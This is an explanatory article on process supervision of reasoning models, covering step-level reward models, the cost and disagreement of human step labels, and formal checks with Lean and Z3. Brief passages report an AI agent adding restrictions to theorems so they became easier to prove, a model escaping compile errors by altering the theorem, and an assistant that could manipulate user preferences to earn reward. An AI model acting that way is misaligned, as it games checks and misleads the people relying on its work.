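# The cost of checking every reasoning step in process supervision, and the proposed replacements for human annotators

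## Process supervision and what it means for a step to be correct

Large language models do better on mathematics and logic problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. To improve this written reasoning, developers can give a model feedback on only its final answer (outcome supervision) or on each step (process supervision). Process supervision therefore needs step labels, which mark whether each step of a solution is correct.

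Outcome labels cost almost nothing in mathematics, because a short program can compare the final answer with a known one. No such program exists for the steps in between. Experts can label them, but slowly and at high cost, and a strict formal check requires someone to translate each step into a language that a machine can verify. Researchers have therefore tried other sources of step labels. They finish a partial solution many times and count how often the answer is right, ask another language model, or use software that checks logic. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) still identifies the central challenge for this kind of training as obtaining reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation. Part of the difficulty is that a step can be "correct" in more than one sense, and the substitutes for human labels measure different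 ones.

For example, in an algebra problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. The flawed solution below is invented.

1. Call the numerator $x$. The denominator is then $3x - 7$.
2. So $x/(3x - 7) = 2/5$.
3. Cross-multiplying, $5x = 2(3x - 7)$.
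4. So $5x = 6x - 14$.
5. Subtracting $6x$ from both sides, $-x = 14$.
6. So $x = 14$.

Step 5 should read $-x = -14$. Step 6 then drops a second minus sign, and the two errors cancel. A program that checks only the answer marks the whole solution as correct. A careful reader who labels each step marks the first four as correct and step 5 as wrong.

### What a process reward model computes

The generator, the model that writes the solutions, usually gets its feedback from a second model that learns to imitate the labels. This can be an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns to score a whole solution by whether its final answer is right, or a process reward model (PRM), which learns to score each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches, and it used grade-school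 problems. Lightman and colleagues followed with harder competition problems and PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels.

A PRM takes the problem $x$ and the solution up to some step $t$, and outputs a number $q_t$ between 0 and 1. It is a language model with a modified output. For example, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the layer that predicts the next token with two small layers that produce a single score, and trains that score at the last token of each step.

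Training compares these scores with the labels. Write $y_t = 1$ for a correct step and $y_t = 0$ for an incorrect one, and let $A$ be the set of labelled steps. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, average over all labelled steps in the training data. For a single solution it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\big[\,y_t \log q_t + (1 - y_t)\log(1 - q_t)\,\big].$$

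If the PRM gives the faulty step 5 a score of 0.9, that step adds $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3, to the sum, whereas a score of 0.1 would add only about 0.1. Training reduces this sum, which pushes the scores toward the labels. An ORM can use the same formula with one label for the entire solution. Zhang and colleagues use squared error when the labels are fractions instead of yes or no.

Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. If labelling stops at the first error, every labelled step has only correct steps before it, so $q_t$ estimates the chance that step $t$ is correct given that the earlier ones are, and the product estimates the chance that the solution contains no error. The common alternative is to take the minimum, which scores a solution by its worst step. Suppose a PRM scores the six steps above at 0.99, 0.98,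 0.98, 0.97, 0.15 and 0.40. The product is about 0.06 and the minimum is 0.15, so either method would rank this solution below an error-free one whose steps all score 0.97.

Multiplying the step scores penalises longer solutions. Twenty steps at 0.95 each give 0.36, while six give 0.74. The choice between product and minimum made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' tests, where their PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

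Those percentages come from best-of-N, the simplest use of a reward model. This method samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one with the highest score. A PRM can also choose among unfinished solutions. In beam search, the generator proposes several next steps for each of a few partial solutions, the PRM scores them, and the search continues from only the best few.

The other main use of step scores is as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes solutions and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. An ORM gives one reward, at the end of the solution, whereas *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives one after each step. Gan and colleagues say this should help when every attempt at a hard problem fails. GRPO, a popular algorithm, rates each solution relative to others for the same problem, so if they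 all fail, their rewards are equal and the generator learns nothing from them. Step scores could still distinguish an attempt that went wrong in its fifth line from one that went wrong in its first.

### Validity, value and progress

A step is *valid* if it follows from the problem and the steps before it. A mathematics teacher checks for validity, which does not depend on who writes the rest of the solution.

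The *value* of a step is the chance that a given model reaches the right answer from there:

$$V_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t),$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_t$ are the steps so far and the given model writes the remainder. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step in exactly this way.

*Progress* is the change in value that the step brings, $V_t - V_{t-1}$. Reinforcement learning researchers call it the step's advantage. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) propose it as the right quantity to reward.

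The table applies all three to the flawed solution, using invented values for a middling model that starts with an 80% chance of solving the problem.

| Step | Valid? | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Denominator is $3x - 7$ | yes | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 2. $x/(3x - 7) = 2/5$ | yes | 0.94 | +0.04 |
| 3. $5x = 2(3x - 7)$ | yes | 0.95 | +0.01 |
| 4. $5x = 6x - 14$ | yes | 0.98 | +0.03 |
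| 5. $-x = 14$ | no | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| 6. $x = 14$ | not from step 5 | 1.00 | +0.40 |

Step 5 is invalid, but its value is 0.60 because a model continuing from it often uses step 4 to recover the sign. Step 5 would therefore count as correct under a rule that accepts any step from which the model succeeds more than half the time. Step 6 is also invalid, since $x = 14$ does not follow from $-x = 14$, yet it makes more progress than any other step.

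Valid steps can also score badly. Squaring both sides after step 4 gives $25x^2 = (6x - 14)^2$, which is true but has a second solution, 14/11, that does not satisfy the original equation. A model that is weak at algebra may well give 14/11 as its answer, so value falls and progress is negative. A line that restates the question is valid but makes roughly no progress.

A step's value and progress depend on the model used to measure them. A very strong model would catch the slip in step 5 nearly every time, so the step's value would be close to 1. Setlur and colleagues emphasize that a model shows almost no progress at any step if it succeeds from every step or fails from every step. They therefore measure progress with a separate model, chosen so that its chances of success change from step to step.

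They argue against ranking steps by value during search. Suppose one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising partial solution, and another raises it by 0.20 from a poorer one. Ranking by value can keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one, because value also depends on the steps that came before. They also reject rewarding validity, arguing that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. That is reasonable if the goal is a right answer, but much less so if the goal is a valid written argument, because rewarding progress would reward step 6.

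Human labels do not measure pure validity either. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to look for a "major mistake", which covered false statements and any step that had to be undone to reach the correct solution. The second criterion is closer to value. Lightman and colleagues gave a positive label only to correct steps that advanced the solution, and a neutral label to correct steps that did not.

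*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the name "PRM" covers more than one kind of model. Zhang and colleagues would reserve it for models that judge the current step and call the others value models. The distinction matters because labels from sampled completions measure value. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that much of the recent literature does not specify which kind of model is meant, and that training on one kind of label and testing on the other had become common.

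### Why labelling stops at the first error

It is unclear how to label step 6. Its conclusion is true and follows from step 4, but it doesn't follow from step 5. Had it read $x = -14$, it would have followed from step 5 but been false. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, cites this kind of ambiguity as the reason it asks only for the earliest wrong step. Lightman and colleagues also had practical reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It simplifies the comparison with outcome supervision, because both methods then give the same information about correct solutions and differ only in whether they locate the mistake in incorrect ones. It also limits the labelling cost, because annotators without a reference answer already have to look for the first mistake to judge a solution.

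Conventions vary for handling the steps after the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues count everything from the first major mistake onward as incorrect, so each label describes the solution so far rather than the step alone. Zhang and colleagues delete the later steps from the training data. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, labels a later step correct if it coherently restates the current position and incorrect if it uses the earlier error as a premise to advance the argument.

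The price of stopping early has gone up. Current reasoning models write long traces in which they try an idea, notice a mistake and go back, and a label that ends at the first error records none of the recovery. Gan and colleagues model it explicitly. Their PRM estimates for each step a probability $\alpha_t$ that it breaks a sound argument and a probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs a broken one. The chance $p_t$ that the argument is sound after step $t$ is then

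$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - \alpha_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1.$$

The first-error convention amounts to assuming that repair is impossible. Every $\beta_t$ is then zero, and $p_t$ is the product of the terms $1 - \alpha_t$, which is the usual product of step scores.

### The alignment motive

Lightman and colleagues also make a safety argument for process supervision. They argue that it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for good behaviour, and a model may learn to exploit that proxy. Uesato and colleagues were particularly interested in errors that an easy check of the answer would miss. One of their models, asked how many face masks someone uses every two days, wrote that there are "2 days in a day" but still gave the correct answer, 12.

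Uesato and colleagues are concerned with uses beyond arithmetic. An assistant rewarded for overall user satisfaction could gain by nudging users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If reviewers instead rate each action on its merits, the action earns nothing from a later shift in preferences. Uesato and colleagues present this as a motivation that experiments have yet to confirm. They expect mathematics to understate the difference between process and outcome supervision, since wrong steps there usually lead to wrong answers.

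In some settings, models often reach the right answer through wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions by open models from 2024 that reached the correct answer. The experts found errors in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. More recent work suggests that many such errors don't affect the argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classifies 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but reached the right answer. In 22 of them, the error was repaired, appeared in an exploratory branch or a side remark, or made no difference to the conclusion. The other two had a substantive gap in the supporting argument. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), more than 80% of the erroneous steps by two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, were never used to reach a conclusion, although the share was low for some other models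 on competition problems. A raw count of invalid steps therefore overstates how often a model reaches the right answer through an invalid argument.

The definitions limit the safety argument in two ways. First, a valid trace does not necessarily show how the model arrived at its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls this separate property faithfulness. Second, the argument assumes that the labels measure validity. Setlur and colleagues explicitly supervise steps as an indirect way to maximise correct outcomes, and a PRM trained on value similarly rewards steps that tend to lead to the right answer, whether or not they are sound. Training with cheap value labels may make a generator more accurate, but it doesn't directly reward reasoning that a person would endorse.

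## Why people cannot label every step

The most direct way to reward reasoning that people endorse is to have people label the steps. DeepMind did this in 2022 for grade-school word problems, and OpenAI did it in 2023 for competition mathematics, with about 80 times as many labels. Both efforts produced useful reward models, but both required much screening, checking and discarding.

### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

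Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model answers wrongly, and trace error, the share of right-answer solutions in which human raters find at least one wrong step.

They trained the model in several ways. In one outcome-based method, it learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, and in another, process-based method, it imitated solutions written by people. They then sampled 96 solutions per problem and chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model.

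| Training | Choice among samples | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own right-answer solutions | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own right-answer solutions | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
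| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The best earlier error rates were 16.8% for final answers and 14.0% for traces, and both fell. The kind of supervision had little effect on final answers but a large effect on the reasoning behind them.

Human step labels contributed little to this result, though, since only the PRM used them and it did about as well as the ORM. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the ORM had in effect learned to recognise correct steps, because its scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They warn that this may not hold in other domains.

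The trace error rates are also rough estimates. For the model with the lowest rate, at least one of two raters found a mistake in 6.8% of the solutions, but the two never found a mistake in the same solution. The reported 3.4% is the average of 6.8% and 0%.

Finding people who could do the work was hard even at this level. Candidates were given four solutions in which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake, and had to find that mistake in at least three of them. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed. Four of those later disagreed too often with the other annotators, and discarding their work removed 21% of the training labels, leaving 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The researchers had also asked annotators to rewrite each faulty step, but dropped the request because they could not specify the task precisely enough or easily measure agreement on it.

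### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues took their problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and generated all the solutions with one fine-tuned version of GPT-4. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label let the researchers decide later how to treat borderline cases. Counting neutral steps as incorrect instead of correct lowered the PRM's best-of-N result by only 0.8 percentage points.

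At first, labellers rated several possible next steps at each point in a solution and could write their own if all were bad. Many of the suggested steps were repetitive, and labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. This phase produced only about 5% of the labels. After that, labellers worked through complete solutions and stopped at the first step they rated negative.

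Lightman and colleagues also selected which solutions to show labellers. A solution with a wrong final answer must contain a mistake, so if the current PRM scores it highly, the PRM has missed that mistake. They call these "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. In each of ten rounds, they sampled new solutions, sent the most convincing wrong ones to labellers, and retrained the PRM on all the data collected so far.

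Labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After the researchers removed the quality-control items and the steps that labellers could not complete, about 800,000 labels remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers had to pass a 30-question screening test by matching the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time.

The resulting PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. It beat both an ORM and majority voting at every number of samples, and the gap widened as the number grew. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 samples each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. DeepMind, by contrast, found that the two kinds of supervision give similar final-answer accuracy. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference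 to scale, since in their experiments a little process supervision also did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that active learning, which means choosing which examples to label, made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. The estimate comes from a simulation in which their large PRM replaced the human labellers and a small model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Four fifths of the solutions selected were the wrong ones that the small model rated most convincing, and the rest were the most convincing of those left. Retraining the small model between rounds, as in the real collection, made the simulated process unstable and brought no further gain. The estimate therefore applies to a simpler procedure than the real collection, without the effects of human fatigue. People may also make more mistakes on solutions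 chosen for being convincing.

Because of this selection, only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly. The set therefore contains relatively few right answers reached through bad reasoning, which bears on the safety argument for process supervision. DeepMind's training labels are similarly skewed because Uesato and colleagues annotated only problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong.

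### What the labels cost

The cost of a labelled dataset is roughly a product of its parts:

$$\text{cost} = P \times S \times T \times \frac{m}{60} \times w \times \frac{r}{k}$$

Here $P$ is the number of problems, $S$ the number of solutions per problem, $T$ the number of steps an annotator reads per solution, $m$ the minutes per step, and $w$ the hourly wage. The last factor covers repeat labelling, where $r$ is the number of annotators per solution and $k$ is the share of solutions on which they agree enough for researchers to keep the label.

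PRM800K has 12,000 problems, with about 6 solutions per problem and 11 labelled steps per solution, or about 800,000 labels in total. If a single annotator labels each step, taking one minute at $30 an hour, and nothing is discarded, the work takes about 13,300 hours and costs $400,000. The time per step and the wage are both guesses, and the cost is proportional to each.

Researchers can reduce $T$ by having annotators stop at the first error, and $S$ by using active learning. The other factors depend mainly on how hard the material is.

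Setting $r$ to 1 is optimistic, because the chance of a labelling mistake grows with the length of the solution. If an annotator judges each step correctly 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of labelling a 20-step solution without a mistake is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. In a sound solution, every mistake marks a correct step as wrong, so 64% of sound 20-step solutions would receive a "first error" that isn't there. Labelling would then stop, leaving the correct steps after it unlabelled.

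A majority vote among three such annotators raises accuracy to 99.3% per step, and the share of 20-step solutions labeled without a mistake to 86%, at three times the price. Real mistakes are not independent, however, and cluster on difficult steps, so one annotator would probably label more than 36% of solutions without a mistake. But the three annotators would also tend to make the same mistakes, so the vote would help less than this calculation suggests.

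### How often experts disagree

Annotators agree much less about whether reasoning is sound when the final answer is right. In DeepMind's training data, where the final answers were mostly wrong, two annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. On solutions with right answers, they agreed 87% of the time about whether the reasoning was sound, but most of those solutions are fine, so two raters who approve nearly everything will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.915 in the first case, after the least reliable annotators were removed, and 0.34 in the second. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer often comes with a fairly clear-cut mistake, whereas a flaw behind a right answer can be subtle. Human labels are therefore least reliable for flawed solutions with right answers, which checking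 the final answer cannot catch.

Annotators disagree more often on harder problems. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training and assigned three to each solution. If the three disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of solutions, mainly because no three of the five annotators agreed. Among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators were unanimous on 95.9% of the sound solutions to grade-school problems, but on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

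In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite the 30% figure as a reason to look for alternatives to human annotation. The figure overstates how often annotators disagreed about whether a solution was wrong, because they had to name the same earliest error. Five people could all reject a solution and still disagree about where it first went wrong. Disagreement about location still matters for training a PRM, since the location of the error is the information that process supervision adds.

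Discussion between annotators seems to help somewhat. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected error labels for *LSR-Ben*, a set of science and logic problems whose solutions averaged 13.7 steps. Three annotators labeled each solution. Those who disagreed read one another's reasons and could change their minds over two rounds, and a label was accepted if two of the three agreed. The project still discarded about 15% of its solutions. Part of the improvement over ProcessBench must come from the looser agreement rule, and some may come from annotators deferring to one another.

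With three annotators per solution and a 30% discard rate, the earlier estimate for a dataset the size of PRM800K rises from $400,000 and 13,300 hours to about $1.7 million and 57,000 hours.

### Proofs take far longer than a minute a step

One minute per step is far too low an estimate for advanced proofs. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 52 annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, checked solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, and the longest took up to four hours. The 200 solutions therefore required about 510 hours of expert time, an average of over 16 minutes for each of their 1,860 steps.

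Labeling took so long because annotators following the instructions spend much of their effort on mathematics that the solution leaves out. When a step uses a theorem, they have to confirm that all its assumptions hold, that the solution states its conclusion correctly, and that the conclusion applies to the problem. If a solution handles a second case "by a similar argument", they have to work out whether the first argument carries over. They also have to look for missing cases, because a proof that omits one is wrong even if every sentence in it is true.

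At this rate, 800,000 labels would take about 219,000 hours, or 110 people working full time for a year. If people with the right training cost $60 an hour, again an assumption, the labels would cost about $13 million. A large AI company could afford that, but it would have more trouble finding the people, and it would need to find them again for the next subject.

Long records are slow to check even when the annotator gives no step labels. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) collected human verdicts on whether AI agents had completed tasks on computers and phones, in runs of up to 100 steps. Three annotators read every screenshot, thought and action in each of 1,128 runs. They all agreed on 75% of the runs, and senior reviewers examined the rest. The work took roughly 800 hours, including a second review of the hardest cases, or about 47 minutes for each of the 1,019 runs kept. Each run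 received one verdict, along with ratings for successes and error tags for failures. Labeling every action would presumably have taken longer.

### Why labels age

Step labels are expensive and do not last, because they describe the mistakes of particular models. PRM800K covers mistakes that one version of GPT-4 made in 2023, and active learning narrowed the set further to those that the PRM used at the time missed. Newer generators write in a different style and make different mistakes. Outside researchers also have fewer labels to use, since according to *StepWiser* (2025) most human step labels belong to proprietary models that they cannot access.

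Some recent evidence suggests that PRM800K's human labels have aged. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model on PRM800K and another on newer, machine-labelled proofs. The PRM800K copy did better on ProcessBench, whose solutions come from models released by 2024. But it was little better than chance at picking the best of several proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

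This comparison mixes the age of the data with its subject matter, because problems in PRM800K have short final answers and olympiad problems often ask for proofs. Training on the old labels still raised the model's balanced accuracy on the Hard2Verify solutions from 37.1% to 63.1%, compared with 72.8% for the newer data. Automatic labels have the same problem. The largest PRM by Zhang and colleagues, which learned from such labels, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task with Hard2Verify's newer proofs.

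Errors also take more work to find as generators improve. If the share of wrong steps falls from one in 20 to one in 100, an annotator has to read 100 steps on average to reach the first error instead of 20, and that error is probably subtler.

Some projects save expert time by having people check a model's labels instead of writing their own. For *Beyond the First Error* (2025), annotators with bachelor's or graduate degrees saw each step with a model's verdict and stated reasons, and accepted the label only if both seemed reasonable. These checks help estimate how accurate a model's labels are, but annotators must still be able to follow each step, and a plausible explanation may lead them to accept a wrong verdict.

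Understanding each step is becoming the main obstacle for annotators. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that AI systems now write long proofs, including solutions to long-open problems, and that checking them step by step "is becoming a bottleneck". So far, annotators of mathematical solutions have usually had an answer key. Uesato and colleagues gave theirs a reference solution, Lightman and colleagues the final answer, and Pandit and colleagues the official competition solutions. Zheng and colleagues added reference solutions after their doctoral-level annotators hesitated without them, which had reduced both speed and quality. A new proof of an open problem comes with no reference solution, and few people may know the field well enough to check it without one.

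## What a formal check of a written step requires

Software can check a proof that no available expert understands, and it does not need a reference solution. But a model's solution must first be translated into a formal language, and the translation can be wrong because the solution's prose and algebra leave out many details.

### What solvers and proof assistants guarantee

A solver such as Z3 searches for values that make a logical formula true. To check whether a conclusion $C$ follows from premises $P_1, \dots, P_n$, a user asks about the case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails:

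$$P_1 \land \dots \land P_n \land \lnot C.$$

If the solver shows that no values satisfy this formula, the conclusion follows. If it finds values that do, they are a counterexample. It can also reach neither result, for example because it runs out of time.

A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof that a person or model has written in its language. Its kernel, a small core program, confirms that every inference follows from Lean's rules, axioms and previously proved theorems. Lean also has automated tactics that find routine proofs, which the kernel checks like any other. People can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, so a proper check also confirms that no gaps remain and that nobody has added an axiom.

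A formal proof gives about as much certainty as mathematics can, but only about the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of defects in Lean test sets, points to the long-familiar lesson from software verification that a proof guarantees correctness only relative to a specification, and that a mistake in the specification can be as dangerous as a bug in the program.

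### Checking one step

A formal check of a written step involves four tasks: finding the premises the step uses, translating the step into a formal language, proving or refuting the translation, and confirming that the translation means the same as the text. One example is step 3 of the flawed solution above, which goes from $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ to $5x = 2(3x-7)$.

The obvious premise is the equation in step 2. Another premise, which the solution never states, is that $3x - 7 \neq 0$, since a fraction with a zero denominator is undefined. A human reader assumes this because the problem calls $x/(3x-7)$ a fraction.

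Giving the checker every earlier step as a premise fails after the first error. Step 4 implies $x = 14$, and the faulty step 5 implies $x = -14$. These contradict each other, and in standard logic every conclusion follows from contradictory premises. A checker given all the earlier steps would therefore approve step 6, as well as "so $x = 1000$". To find the fault in step 6, the checker has to use only step 5 as a premise, because step 6 relies on no other step.

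A direct translation into Lean looks like this:

```lean
theorem step3 (x : ℝ) (h : x / (3*x - 7) = 2/5) :
    5*x = 2*(3*x - 7)
```

The first line declares that $x$ is a real number and that the premise `h` holds. The second line is the conclusion. The translator had to choose the number type, because the text doesn't specify one. Natural numbers can give wrong results, because Lean rounds their division down, so $2/5$ becomes 0, and stops their subtraction at zero, so $3 - 7$ is also 0. A translator might still choose them because numerators are usually whole.

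A formal check must also specify how to treat division by zero, because this determines whether a step containing it passes. Functions in Lean return a value for every input, and Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, sets $x/0$ to 0. Z3 leaves the result open, so the solver may pick any value that satisfies the formula.

| Formalization of step 3 | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, natural numbers or integers | false | At $x = 5$, both $5/8$ and $2/5$ round down to 0, but $25 \neq 16$ |
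| Lean, real numbers | provable | At $x = 7/3$ the premise becomes $0 = 2/5$, which rules that case out |
| Z3, real numbers | false | At $x = 7/3$ Z3 can set the division by zero to $2/5$, but $35/3 \neq 0$ |
| Lean or Z3, real numbers, with the premise $3x - 7 \neq 0$ | provable | The denominator cannot be zero |

Lean's convention happens to be harmless here. If a solution instead goes from $x/(3x-7) = 0$ to $x = 0$, the step is correct, but in Lean $x = 7/3$ satisfies the premise but not the conclusion. The convention can also hide a fault. Lean can prove $x/x^2 = 1/x$ for every real number, including zero, where a strict marker would object that neither side is defined.

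Checking that a translation means the same as the original is therefore a separate task from proving it, and experts find it hard. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) gives the example of a textbook statement that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. A model's Lean translation looked right, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition and lacks the identity. Three human reviewers rated the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

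*FormalRx* (2026) classifies such mistakes into 29 types, including the wrong type of object, truncation, a missing premise and a redundant one. An extra premise can make a hard theorem easy to prove. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), a University of Washington researcher describes using an AI agent to formalize results from a paper. The agent had nearly finished when the researcher noticed that it had added restrictions to some of the theorems. When asked to remove them, the agent tried to derive them from the original assumptions and sometimes got stuck.

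### Why a failed proof does not show that a step is wrong

If a checker has found no proof of a step after ten minutes, the step may still be correct. The translation may be false, as with the natural numbers above. Mathlib may lack a theorem that the step relies on. The prover may have needed more time, or the text may have skipped an intermediate step that a reader would fill in without noticing.

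The prover may also be bad at writing Lean. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of advanced algebra problems, had Lean experts examine attempts by two DeepSeek models that were mathematically correct but failed in Lean. The experts found weak command of Lean's syntax, type system or proof style in 106 of 110 attempts. Invented or misused Mathlib theorems were also common. Projects that check steps with Lean have to allow for such failures. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) records "translated but not proved" as a separate outcome, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that many steps that failed in Lean were mathematically sound.

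A proof of a step's negation is a better reason to call the step wrong. For step 5, the formal statement is that every real number with $5x = 6x - 14$ also satisfies $-x = 14$, and $x = 14$ is a counterexample. A check can then prove a step, refute it or leave it unresolved. Marking unresolved steps as wrong labels some correct steps as wrong in the training data, while dropping them leaves mostly steps that are easy to formalize. A refutation is also reliable only if the translation is correct, since the natural-number version of step 3 has a counterexample too.

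A more powerful prover leaves fewer steps unresolved, but it can also approve steps that the written solution doesn't justify. Suppose a solution jumps from the problem statement straight to "so $x = 14$". A good prover would fill in the missing algebra and approve the step. That is fine for establishing whether the claim is true, but the written argument may still have a gap that a human marker would penalise.

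### What no checker can decide

The choice of number type can also determine whether a theory is *decidable*, meaning that a program can take any statement in its language and always stop with the right answer. Alfred Tarski proved that the arithmetic of real numbers, with addition, multiplication and comparison, is decidable, and this covers all the algebra in the example. Whole-number arithmetic is decidable with addition alone, but not with both addition and multiplication. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution.

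General first-order logic, the language of "for all" and "there exists", is undecidable. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows from its premises, but the search may never end if it doesn't. Even decidable problems can be slow to solve. For statements about whole numbers with addition alone, the worst-case running time grows at least doubly exponentially with the length of the statement.

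These results limit the search for proofs, whereas checking a finished proof is routine. They probably also matter less for written steps, because someone who writes a sound step usually has a short argument in mind, so a fairly short proof should exist. The problem is mostly with unsound or very incomplete steps, where a search may find neither a proof nor a counterexample, however long it runs.

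Reasoning outside mathematics often has no agreed formal statement. One example is the step "the contract requires reasonable notice, and the tenant got two days, so the landlord broke the contract". A translator could add the premise that two days is not reasonable notice. The conclusion then follows trivially, but the software hasn't checked the premise, which is the part a lawyer would dispute. In medicine, symptoms make a disease likely without implying it, and a later test result can overturn a diagnosis, whereas in standard logic an extra premise never invalidates a conclusion. Formal systems for probability exist, but they need numbers that the written reasoning rarely supplies. Many lines in a reasoning trace, such as "let's try a smaller case first", also make no claim to check.

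### How accurate translations are

Researchers call a formal statement *faithful* if it means the same as the original text. (This is separate from whether a trace is faithful to how a model reached its answer.) *Beyond Compilation* measures faithfulness on 227 statements from university textbooks in algebra, topology and analysis. A translation passes if it compiles, meaning Lean accepts it as well formed, and two model judges each rate its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10.

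An agent built on GPT-5.2 wrote translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% both compiled and passed the judges. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but failed the judges and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of the agent's compiling translations were wrong.

When GPT-5.2 could see Lean's error messages and revise, it produced more good translations but also more that compiled and were rejected by the judges. Without tools, it produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With the error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. The model can remove an error by fixing the code or by changing the theorem.

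Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83.3% for each. Two models reviewed the 54 rejections, classed only 4 as translation errors, and attributed most of the others to judge error. In a human audit of the older agent, about 96% of accepted translations were faithful. If that rate holds here and the review is right, each newer model translated roughly 90% of the statements faithfully. The estimate is rough because Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers and the textbooks may have been in both newer models' training data.

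As translators improve, a judge's rejections become less informative. Let $e$ be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, $f$ the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and $m$ the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones, 79% of the translations it rejects are actually unfaithful when 30% of all translations are, but only 8% when 1% are. Human reviewers also often disagree about faithfulness. On 69 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected, pairs of reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time.

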